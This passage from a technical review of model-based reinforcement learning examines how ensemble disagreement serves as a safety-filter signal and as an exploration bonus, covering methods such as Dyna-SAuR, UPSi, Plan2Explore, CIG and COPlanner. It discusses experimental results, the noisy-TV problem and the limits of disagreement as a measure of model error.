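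### Safety filters built on ensemble uncertainty

A high average return can hide occasional serious failures, which a safety filter has to prevent one by one. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train such a filter entirely in imagined Infoprop rollouts. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, starts with some real data and a definition of failure, such as a fall, and repeats four steps:

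1. It trains an ensemble on all the real data so far and marks the states and actions where Infoprop's single-step entropy is below a limit as certain.
2. It trains the filter in the model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step that is both safe and certain. If the agent fails or enters an uncertain region, the rollout ends with a penalty as large as the total reward for never failing.
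3. It trains the control policy with the filter switched on. At each state, the filter divides the possible actions into allowed and forbidden ones, and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one.
4. It adds the new real data to the dataset. The certain region should then grow, so the next filter can allow more.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on Walker and on a cart-pole that had to reach a distant goal, with ten runs each. On the cart-pole task, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run. The three algorithms they compared it with each had at least 100 times as many failures during training. One of these, the Infoprop agent without a filter, earned higher returns than Dyna-SAuR but failed far more often. Cutting off uncertain rollouts alone therefore didn't make the agent safe, although it may have made the policy's training data more accurate.

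It isn't clear how much of the reduction came from avoiding uncertain regions, because the main ablations don't include a filter that avoids predicted failures but ignores uncertainty. They change how the filter represents forbidden actions, the penalty for being too restrictive, and the choice of starting states. Eisele and colleagues note that safety in the model carries over to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate throughout the region it marks as certain. In their 2026 overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues add that Dyna-SAuR gives no rigorous guarantees. On Walker, returns were high but stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues consider it a limitation that the certain region grows slowly in high-dimensional problems.

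UPSi, from *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), checks each action by planning ahead instead of learning a filter. It computes a set of states the system could reach and changes the action if it can't find a plan that satisfies the safety constraints. The plan must also stay where the ensemble's uncertainty is low. In training with MBPO, a simplified version of UPSi violated the constraints much less often than an earlier ensemble-based filter while maintaining MBPO's performance.

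A separate test on a cart-pole compared UPSi's predicted sets with 100,000 simulated trajectories, and the sets consistently covered the states the system reached. The test assumed that the constants in the error bound were known and that the model stayed within its certain region. It therefore supports the calculation that turns an error bound into a safe set, but doesn't show that disagreement can supply the bound.

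### When disagreement replaces a measure of danger

Dyna-SAuR and UPSi define failure separately from uncertainty. A simpler design penalises plans in proportion to the disagreement and treats that penalty as the safety measure. The penalty comes from work on fixed datasets, such as MOPO and MOReL, where it discourages policies from relying on predictions that the agent can't check. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested the penalty as a defence against collisions.

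Wang's simulated robot had to cross a 10-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It observed them only through 32 distance readings from a laser scanner, with a range of 5 metres. The planner compared 50 action sequences of ten steps each, and minimised

$$\text{distance to the goal} + 0.01\sum_t\|a_t\|^2 + \lambda R$$

where $R$ is a measure of risk and $\lambda$ its weight. For an ensemble of three networks, the measure was the average spread of their predictions along the plan. Wang compared it with three alternatives: a small network trained to predict collisions from past ones, the predicted time to a collision, and the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle. The table shows the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

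| Weight $\lambda$ | Model disagreement | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Penalising disagreement appears to have made the robot less safe, but the increase in its collision rate from 26% to 34% is not conclusive. A difference this large between two independent sets of 200 episodes would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Wang used the same 200 starting situations for every setting, but reports no test of this increase. It is also unclear which model produced the 26% baseline, because in Wang's comparison of models the ensemble without a penalty collided in 38% of episodes and the three other models in 12% to 18%. The evidence that those three models collide less often than the ensemble is much stronger than the evidence that the penalty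 increased collisions.

Wang also compared the uncertainty at about 50,000 visited states with how close the robot actually was to an obstacle. The correlation was 0.108 overall, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. These figures pool four models, only one of which was an ensemble. For the others, Wang estimated uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network and measuring how much its predictions changed.

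Disagreement can track model error well and still correlate poorly with danger, because the models can correctly agree that a plan ends in a collision. Suppose that all three networks predict that one plan takes the robot to within 5 centimetres of an obstacle. For another plan, their predictions differ by 30 centimetres, but the nearest obstacle is 3 metres away. The disagreement may accurately reflect the error in both cases, yet the penalty favours the dangerous plan. Wang explains the result similarly, saying that the moving obstacles were predictable once the robot had seen them, while the models disagreed more in open areas with little data. The penalty then pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps.

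Wang does not report how well disagreement correlates with prediction error, which would be the relevant test here. But all four models passed a general calibration check, so they may have estimated their own errors reasonably well.

The planner's objective also had no term for obstacles apart from $R$, so with disagreement as the risk measure, no term penalized collisions. An agent would normally penalize predicted collisions and use disagreement to judge whether to believe a prediction of a clear path. Wang's experiment is strong evidence against using disagreement instead of a measure of danger, but it doesn't test using the two together.

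Wang limits the claim to partially observed environments with abrupt costs, such as collisions, and notes that uncertainty penalties make more sense when the agent observes the full state and the dynamics are smooth. The experiments used laser readings, not camera images, and the two distance-based measures would need adapting to each new environment. The models trained only once, on 200 recorded episodes, so the robot never learned from its collisions as an online agent would. More data might not make the penalty safer, because the networks would disagree less about what happens near obstacles as they learned more about them, while the danger stayed the same.

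## Experiments that use disagreement as an exploration bonus

An agent can also treat disagreement as a reward and seek out states and actions where the ensemble members disagree. It records what happens there, and if the model was wrong, retraining on the new data can correct the error. Krogh and Vedelsby sought out disagreement in this way with their square wave, but they could choose any training input, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to find actions that lead to the inputs it needs to learn about.

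### Rewarding disagreement

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five dynamics models, each with its own initial weights and bootstrap sample. The agent's reward was the variance of the models' predictions, $V$. Earlier "curiosity" methods had rewarded prediction error, the distance between the predicted next state and the real one. Prediction error measures model error directly, but the agent learns its value only after acting. The agent can compute disagreement before acting, because it doesn't depend on the outcome. It can also calculate which small change to the action would increase disagreement, instead of finding it by trial and error.

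Pathak and colleagues used this last property on a real robot arm with three objects in front of it. After 700 interactions, about 67% of the arm's actions made contact with objects it had never seen, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy rewarded for prediction error. The two learned policies differed in how they were optimised as well as in their reward, so the gap doesn't show that disagreement better identifies what the model has yet to learn. On standard Atari games, disagreement was optimised by ordinary reinforcement learning and did about as well as earlier methods or slightly better.

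*Model-Based Active Exploration* introduced an algorithm, MAX, that plans several steps ahead to reach disagreement. The agent plans in an imagined environment where a random ensemble member predicts each step and the reward is

$$u(s,a) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}H(p_i)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, so the reward is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. Suppose two members predict whether a ball will roll left or right. If both give each direction a 50% chance, both terms are 1 bit and the reward is zero. If one member is certain of left and the other is certain of right, their average prediction is still 50-50, but their separate predictions have zero entropy, so the reward is 1 bit. The agent therefore gets no reward for randomness that the members agree on.

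*Model-Based Active Exploration* first tests its method, MAX, on a chain of 50 states where the left and right actions have swapped effects in about half the states. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two methods that respond to novelty only after finding it had tried 40% after 60 episodes. Those two methods were also designed to collect task reward, which puts them at a disadvantage in a test of pure exploration. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot using MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes. Versions that did not plan using imagined experience had gone only about halfway by then.

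### Plan2Explore

MAX worked with low-dimensional states. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, extended the idea to camera images with an algorithm called Plan2Explore. It starts with a few random episodes and then repeats five steps:

1. It trains an RSSM, the latent dynamics model that Dreamer uses, on all the recorded images and actions. The encoder turns each image into 1,024 features.
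2. It trains five small networks to predict the features of the next image from the current latent state and action. Each minimises squared error, so it learns to predict the average outcome.
3. It defines the reward for a latent state and action as the variance of the five predictions. This is $V$ with $K-1$ in place of $K$.
4. It trains an exploration policy on imagined rollouts. The RSSM generates the latent states, the five networks supply the reward at each step, and a value network estimates how much disagreement lies further ahead. The policy can therefore learn to take a familiar step that leads to unfamiliar ones.
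5. It runs the policy in the real environment and adds the results to the data.

The target in the second step, the features of the next image, contains information from the real environment, whereas the predictors in Berger and colleagues' Dreamer experiments only imitated the RSSM's own update. Sekar and colleagues also tried predicting parts of the latent state, but image features performed better, possibly because predicting them requires larger networks.

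The fourth step requires disagreement to remain informative in imagined latent states. Berger and colleagues saw disagreement fall in rollouts from unfamiliar states, which would keep the policy from learning about distant rewards, but Khan and Šiljak saw no such fall in their latent model.

#### The link to information gain

Sekar and colleagues derive their reward from the information that the next image is expected to provide about the right model parameters $w$:

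$$G(z,a) = H(x \mid z,a) - H(x \mid z,a,w)$$

Here $G$ is the expected information gain, $x$ is the features of the next image, $z$ is the latent state and $a$ is the action. The first term is the total uncertainty about the features, and the second is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew $w$. MAX estimates the same information gain.

To get from this expression to $V$, Sekar and colleagues treat the five networks as the only possible values of $w$, all equally likely. They also assume that every network predicts the same fixed amount of noise, which makes the second term a constant. The first term is then the entropy of a mixture of five Gaussians. It has no convenient formula, but it grows as the means move apart, so they use the variance of the means instead.

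With only five candidates, an observation can provide at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3, bits of information, which is enough to identify the right one. If all five make the same wrong prediction, the estimated information gain is zero, even though the real outcome would show that they are all wrong. Under this derivation, disagreement therefore estimates information gain but does not measure how far the predictions are from the truth.

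Assuming fixed noise can also make exploration inefficient. If the uncertainty about a one-dimensional mean is Gaussian with variance $V$, and the outcome has noise of variance $\sigma^2$, one observation provides $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+V/\sigma^2)$ bits. With $V = 1$, that is 0.5 bits when $\sigma^2 = 1$ but only 0.007 bits when $\sigma^2 = 100$. Plan2Explore gives both cases the same reward, so it can spend too long in noisy places before $V$ falls.

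#### Results on 20 control tasks

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using only images as input and three runs per task. In the zero-shot test, the agent explored for 3.5 million environment steps without task reward, then received the reward function and trained a task policy entirely in imagination. In the few-shot test, on eight of the tasks, it explored for 1 million steps and then practised the task for 150,000 more. Dreamer received task rewards from the start, over the same total number of steps. The table shows average scores out of 1,000.

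| Agent | Zero-shot, 20 tasks | Few-shot, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Curiosity (prediction error) | 489 | 538 |
| Random exploration | 342 | 155 |
| Dreamer with task rewards | 695 | 700 |

Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average score in the zero-shot test and 92% in the few-shot test, but its performance relative to Dreamer varied widely between tasks. It scored 433 on Hopper Hop without practice, compared with Dreamer's 337, but only 183 on Quadruped Walk, where Dreamer scored 921. In the zero-shot test, curiosity scored higher than Plan2Explore on eight of the 20 tasks and random exploration did so on four, though some of these gaps are tiny.

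To test whether planning ahead matters, Sekar and colleagues also ran a version that used the same disagreement but could plan only one step beyond the recorded states. They call this retrospective disagreement, because the agent must come across a novel region before it can seek it out. On the eight tasks where they tested it, it averaged a zero-shot score of 227, compared with 637 for Plan2Explore. The curiosity agent, which could also plan ahead because it used a network to predict its own prediction error, averaged 442 on the same tasks. Planning ahead therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice between disagreement and prediction error, at least in these nearly deterministic environments.

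#### Counting the same uncertainty twice

Plan2Explore scores each imagined step separately, so a rollout can earn the full reward each time it returns to the same uncertain place. *Model-Based Active Exploration* reports a similar weakness in MAX, which sometimes planned to loop between two uncertain states in the chain. A single visit would have resolved much of the uncertainty, but the plan didn't account for this.

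Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, correct for this by subtracting the disagreement that earlier steps in the rollout already explain. Let $K_{jt}$ measure how similar the members' deviations from their mean are at steps $j$ and $t$, so that $K_{tt}$ is the ordinary disagreement at step $t$. Let $c$ be the estimated noise. For the second step of a rollout, the reward is

$$r_2 = \log\left(K_{22} + c - \frac{K_{12}^2}{K_{11}+c}\right)$$

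Suppose the disagreement is 1 at both steps and $c = 0.1$. If the members disagree about unrelated things at the two steps, $K_{12} = 0$ and the bracketed term equals 1.1. If they disagree in exactly the same way, $K_{12} = 1$ and the term falls to 0.19. Plan2Explore would give the second step a reward of 1 in both cases.

Joseph and colleagues used the same ensemble for CIG and Plan2Explore, so the difference in results comes from the reward. In a grid world with several rooms, CIG completed about ten times as many episodes as Plan2Explore. But in a maze with obstructed doors, a method that rewards rarely visited states and uses no ensemble did about twice as well as CIG.

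### Random environments

A bonus based on prediction error is vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem. An agent in front of a television showing random images can never predict the next one, so it keeps earning a reward for watching. *Curiosity-Critic* and many other exploration papers use versions of this problem as a test.

Suppose pressing a button moves an object by either 0 or 1 metre, with equal probability. The best prediction under squared error is 0.5, which has an expected squared error of 0.25 however often the agent presses the button. If each ensemble member trains on a bootstrap sample of $n$ presses and predicts the average outcome, the variance between members is about $0.25/n$, which is 0.025 after ten presses and 0.00025 after a thousand. Disagreement shrinks because the members all approach the same mean, even though none can predict the next outcome.

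Pathak and colleagues compared ensemble disagreement with prediction error on handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough examples, the disagreement was almost zero for both. The prediction error stayed higher for images of a 1, so an agent rewarded for error would have kept returning to them. In a simulated maze, agents rewarded for disagreement and agents rewarded for error reached the goal about equally well. Disagreement did better when the researchers added a television that the agent could switch to a new random image.

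Later results are mostly consistent with this. When the first state of MAX's chain became a random trap, exploration slowed but still covered the chain. Joseph and colleagues gave three grid-world tasks a random distraction that the agent's actions could trigger. The success rates of methods without an ensemble dropped to almost zero, while CIG and Plan2Explore kept succeeding throughout training.

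#### Where the bonus still fails

The argument that disagreement fades requires the ensemble to train on many outcomes for similar inputs. If the input includes a random image, every image may be new to the members, and they must learn to ignore it before their predictions can agree. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes this failure for random network distillation, a different novelty bonus, which stays high in places with random observations because each visit produces one the agent has never seen. An ensemble could fail in the same way if it doesn't learn which parts of its input are irrelevant.

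Information gain can also be hard to estimate. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), an information-gain bonus improved a Dreamer agent's exploration in deterministic environments but had trouble in stochastic ones. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when noise is the same everywhere, total predicted uncertainty is highest roughly where the model lacks data. When noise differs between states, the total can be high even in places the agent knows well, and only a measure that separates uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to missing data avoids this problem.

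Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, add uncertainty about dynamics, rewards and values to the score of each plan. They say that their disagreement measure for dynamics mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and they separate the two only for the reward model. The method still learned faster on average than a similar planner without the uncertainty bonus on a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

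*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) instead rewards learning progress, meaning a fall in prediction error. Progress stops when only noise is left. But *Curiosity-Critic* notes that measuring progress from a single sample can produce false rewards in noisy places, so this approach also depends on a good estimate of the noise.

#### The same fading hides errors from a planner

Pathak and colleagues also give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, whose movements are extremely hard to predict, though not random. An agent rewarded for prediction error could play with the keys forever. If the ensemble members settle on the same average prediction, their disagreement fades and the agent explores elsewhere.

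That is good for exploration if the model can't learn any more about the keys. But the prediction error remains large, and a planner that treats low disagreement as a sign of accuracy would trust the model's predictions of where each key will land. Because disagreement leaves out error that more training can't reduce, it is a better exploration bonus than prediction error but a worse indicator of total error. A planner also needs an estimate of the remaining variation, such as the variance that probabilistic ensemble members predict.

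### Opposite costs of the same mistake

An unreliable disagreement signal harms an explorer and a cautious planner in different ways:

| Use of disagreement | Members agree but are wrong | Members disagree but their average is right |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that avoids disagreement | May carry out a plan that fails | Rejects a useful plan |
| Explorer that seeks disagreement | Gets no reward for visiting, so may never collect the data that would correct the error | Spends real steps on data that improves the average prediction little |

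During online learning, which errors last depends on whether disagreement is used as a penalty in planning or as an exploration bonus. With a penalty, a shared error can make a plan look too good, but the agent then tries the plan and observes the real outcome. If false disagreement makes the planner reject a good plan, the agent collects no data there, and the members may continue to disagree. With a bonus, false disagreement draws the agent to a region where the new data usually bring the members' predictions together, so the wasted exploration is temporary. A shared error produces no bonus to draw the agent there, so it can persist indefinitely.

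Combining task reward with an exploration bonus therefore corrects more kinds of mistake than using either alone. It still doesn't correct the mistake when every ensemble member underestimates an action's value, unless the agent tries that action at random.

Simpler settings avoid this problem by computing uncertainty from visit counts. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, prove near-optimal regret for an exploring agent in environments with a finite number of states and actions. In their basic analysis, the uncertainty after $N$ visits to a state-action pair is $1/\sqrt{N}$, so it can't be small for a pair the agent has never tried. Neural networks generalise between inputs, so they can learn from far less data, but their predictions can also agree about places the agent has never been.

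A disagreement bonus can mislead exploration. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, model error rose but disagreement fell, so an explorer guided by disagreement would have preferred the normal floor, where it had less to learn.

### When new data corrects an exploited error

Suppose a policy trained inside a world model learns that a robot can run faster by leaning far forward. When the real robot tries this, it falls, and the model can learn from the fall. *Model-Based Active Exploration* suggests that exploration could prevent much of this problem, because the agent would gather data on the difficult parts of the environment before a task policy could exploit the model's errors there.

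An agent that pursues only one task corrects only the model errors it encounters during that task. Sekar and colleagues showed this with the simulated Cheetah. They trained a Dreamer agent to run forward, then used its data to train policies for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. These policies did about as badly as policies trained on data from random actions. Plan2Explore's data was sufficient to train policies for all four tasks, so its model was accurate enough over a wider range of movements.

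The most serious reason correction can fail is that visiting an uncertain state may do lasting harm. In simulation, a fall usually only ends the episode, and the robot starts again, but a real robot that falls down a staircase may not be able to continue. *Model-Based Active Exploration* notes that novelty bonuses can free an agent from a bad routine if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can always get back to where it was, but many real environments are not. A pure explorer is at particular risk because it seeks out actions with unknown consequences. Yao and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises uncertainty alone may take risky actions, however low their expected return.

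More data also doesn't help a model that is too small to represent the dynamics. *Model-Based Active Exploration* assumes that if part of the environment is difficult to learn, the ensemble members will disagree about it and the agent will collect more data there. Experiments by Abbas and colleagues contradict this for ensembles of small networks, whose members settled on similar wrong predictions even with plenty of data. The agent would get no bonus for returning to the states where those predictions are wrong, and the error would remain even if it did return.

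The same is true if the outcome depends on something the model can't observe or has learned to ignore, such as the weight of a box the agent pushes.

Finally, old data can slow the model's correction when the environment changes. Suppose an action had the outcome 0 in 1,000 recorded transitions and now always has the outcome 1. If the model gives all the data equal weight and can't tell the old situation from the new one, it will predict only 0.09 after 100 new transitions. It will take 1,000 new transitions for the prediction to reach 0.5.

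### Curious in the environment, cautious in imagination

An online agent takes real actions to collect data and imagined actions to train its policy. It can therefore seek disagreement when it acts in the environment, because it can learn from the real outcome, and avoid disagreement in imagination, where there is no real outcome to learn from.

MEEE, from Yao and colleagues, combines this kind of exploration with the down-weighting of uncertain imagined samples. At each real step, it adds random noise to the policy's action to create several candidates, and executes the one with the highest value of

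$$Q(s,a) + \lambda V(s,a)$$

where $Q$ is the estimated return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The agent therefore prefers uncertain actions that also look promising. MEEE outperformed MBPO on three of four simulated robots and made little difference on HalfCheetah. On Walker, it reached after 200,000 steps the performance that SAC reached after 2 million.

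Yao and colleagues also tested the exploration bonus without the sample weights. On Humanoid, it did about as well as the full method, but on Walker it did worse than plain MBPO. These differences are uncertain because each task had only four runs, but they don't suggest that the bonus is reliably useful by itself.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, look further ahead. They argue that disagreement after one step is often too small to distinguish between candidate actions. COPlanner draws a few actions from the policy, rolls each one forward for $H$ steps in the model, and chooses the action with the highest score:

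$$\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\left(r_i + \alpha V_i\right)$$

Here $r_i$ and $V_i$ are the predicted reward and the disagreement at step $i$. $\alpha$ is positive when the agent acts in the real environment and negative when it generates imagined rollouts for training, so the imagined rollouts tend to stay where the members agree. The task policy trains only on task reward. In the experiments with MBPO, the planner compared five actions over five steps, with $\alpha = 1$ in the environment and $\alpha = -2$ in imagination.

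Adding COPlanner to MBPO raised average performance by 16.9% on eight DeepMind Control tasks and by 32.8% on four other simulated robots. Adding it to DreamerV3 raised average performance by 9.6% on eight tasks with camera images. COPlanner also sped up learning on one walking task, reaching a score of 700 in about 60,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for MBPO alone.

Wang and colleagues also tested each half of the method separately on four tasks, with eight runs each. The exploration bonus alone improved learning considerably on all four. Cautious rollouts alone helped less, and sometimes hurt learning when the agent used images. In one run of a task with rare rewards, the agent failed to learn, probably because the penalty kept it away from uncertain states that had high rewards. Disagreement was therefore more useful in COPlanner for deciding what data to collect than which predictions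 to avoid.

This ablation doesn't include a version with $\alpha = 0$, which would choose actions by planning ahead for reward alone. Some of the improvement from exploration could therefore come from the planning rather than the disagreement bonus.

### Does the bonus lead to real model error?

Most exploration experiments measure returns or how much of the environment the agent visits. Both can improve because the bonus makes the agent move around more, even if it doesn't lead the agent to where the model is most wrong. Khan and Šiljak's measurements on familiar data give some direct evidence that disagreement identifies larger errors. Among one-step predictions, one in the worst quarter by physical error had higher disagreement than one outside it about 80% of the time, so an explorer choosing between them by disagreement would usually pick the one with the larger error. But their predictors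 trained on a fixed dataset rather than on data selected by the bonus.

Wang and colleagues measured model error while the agent was learning. With physical states, COPlanner's models had much lower prediction errors than MBPO's. With images, COPlanner's error was higher than DreamerV3's at first and later fell well below it. Successful exploration should produce this pattern, since visiting unfamiliar places would raise the error at first. However, each model seems to have been tested on its own agent's data, not on a shared set of transitions. Testing every model on the same held-out transitions would show whether the bonus had reduced error across the environment.

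They also report that disagreement was much lower in COPlanner's imagined rollouts, and conclude that model errors had little effect on the policy. That doesn't follow, because the algorithm chose those rollouts for their low disagreement, and the rollouts could still contain errors shared by all ensemble members.

*Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) used a common test, though for a vision model and with prediction error rather than disagreement as the bonus. A simulated robot arm collected images to train a network that compresses and reconstructs them. The test measured the network's reconstruction error on 3,000 separate images. Adding the world model's prediction error to an existing bonus for visual novelty lowered the reconstruction error by 6.8%. This raw bonus favoured large movements, because they tend to produce large prediction errors. Rewarding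 error above the level expected for each situation and action instead lowered the reconstruction error by 14.5%.

Disagreement may need a similar correction. On Push-T, it also rose with the amount of movement, so an agent that seeks disagreement might make large movements whose outcomes it can already predict fairly well. One way to test this is to divide the disagreement by its usual level for movements of that size.

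In the broadest recent comparison, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested 24 exploration rewards with the basic Plan2Explore method and DreamerV3's world model. The rewards affected the model only through the data the agent collected, and they judged each model by how well it supported new tasks. Across 25 control tasks with readings of the robot's own joints, disagreement was among the best rewards, along with CIG and a reward that combines novelty within an episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime. Many methods matched an agent trained on the task reward, so these tasks don't separate the best rewards very well.

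The results were different in Craftax, a survival game in which the agent sees images and must gather resources and make tools. The best method reached only 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task reward, and many exploration rewards were no better than random actions. Simple prediction error did especially well. Keller and colleagues suggest that a richer environment and better features may make a more elaborate reward unnecessary. A smaller test in *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) also found only modest gains from a disagreement bonus. In that test, prioritizing informative recorded data consistently reduced the dynamics model's error.
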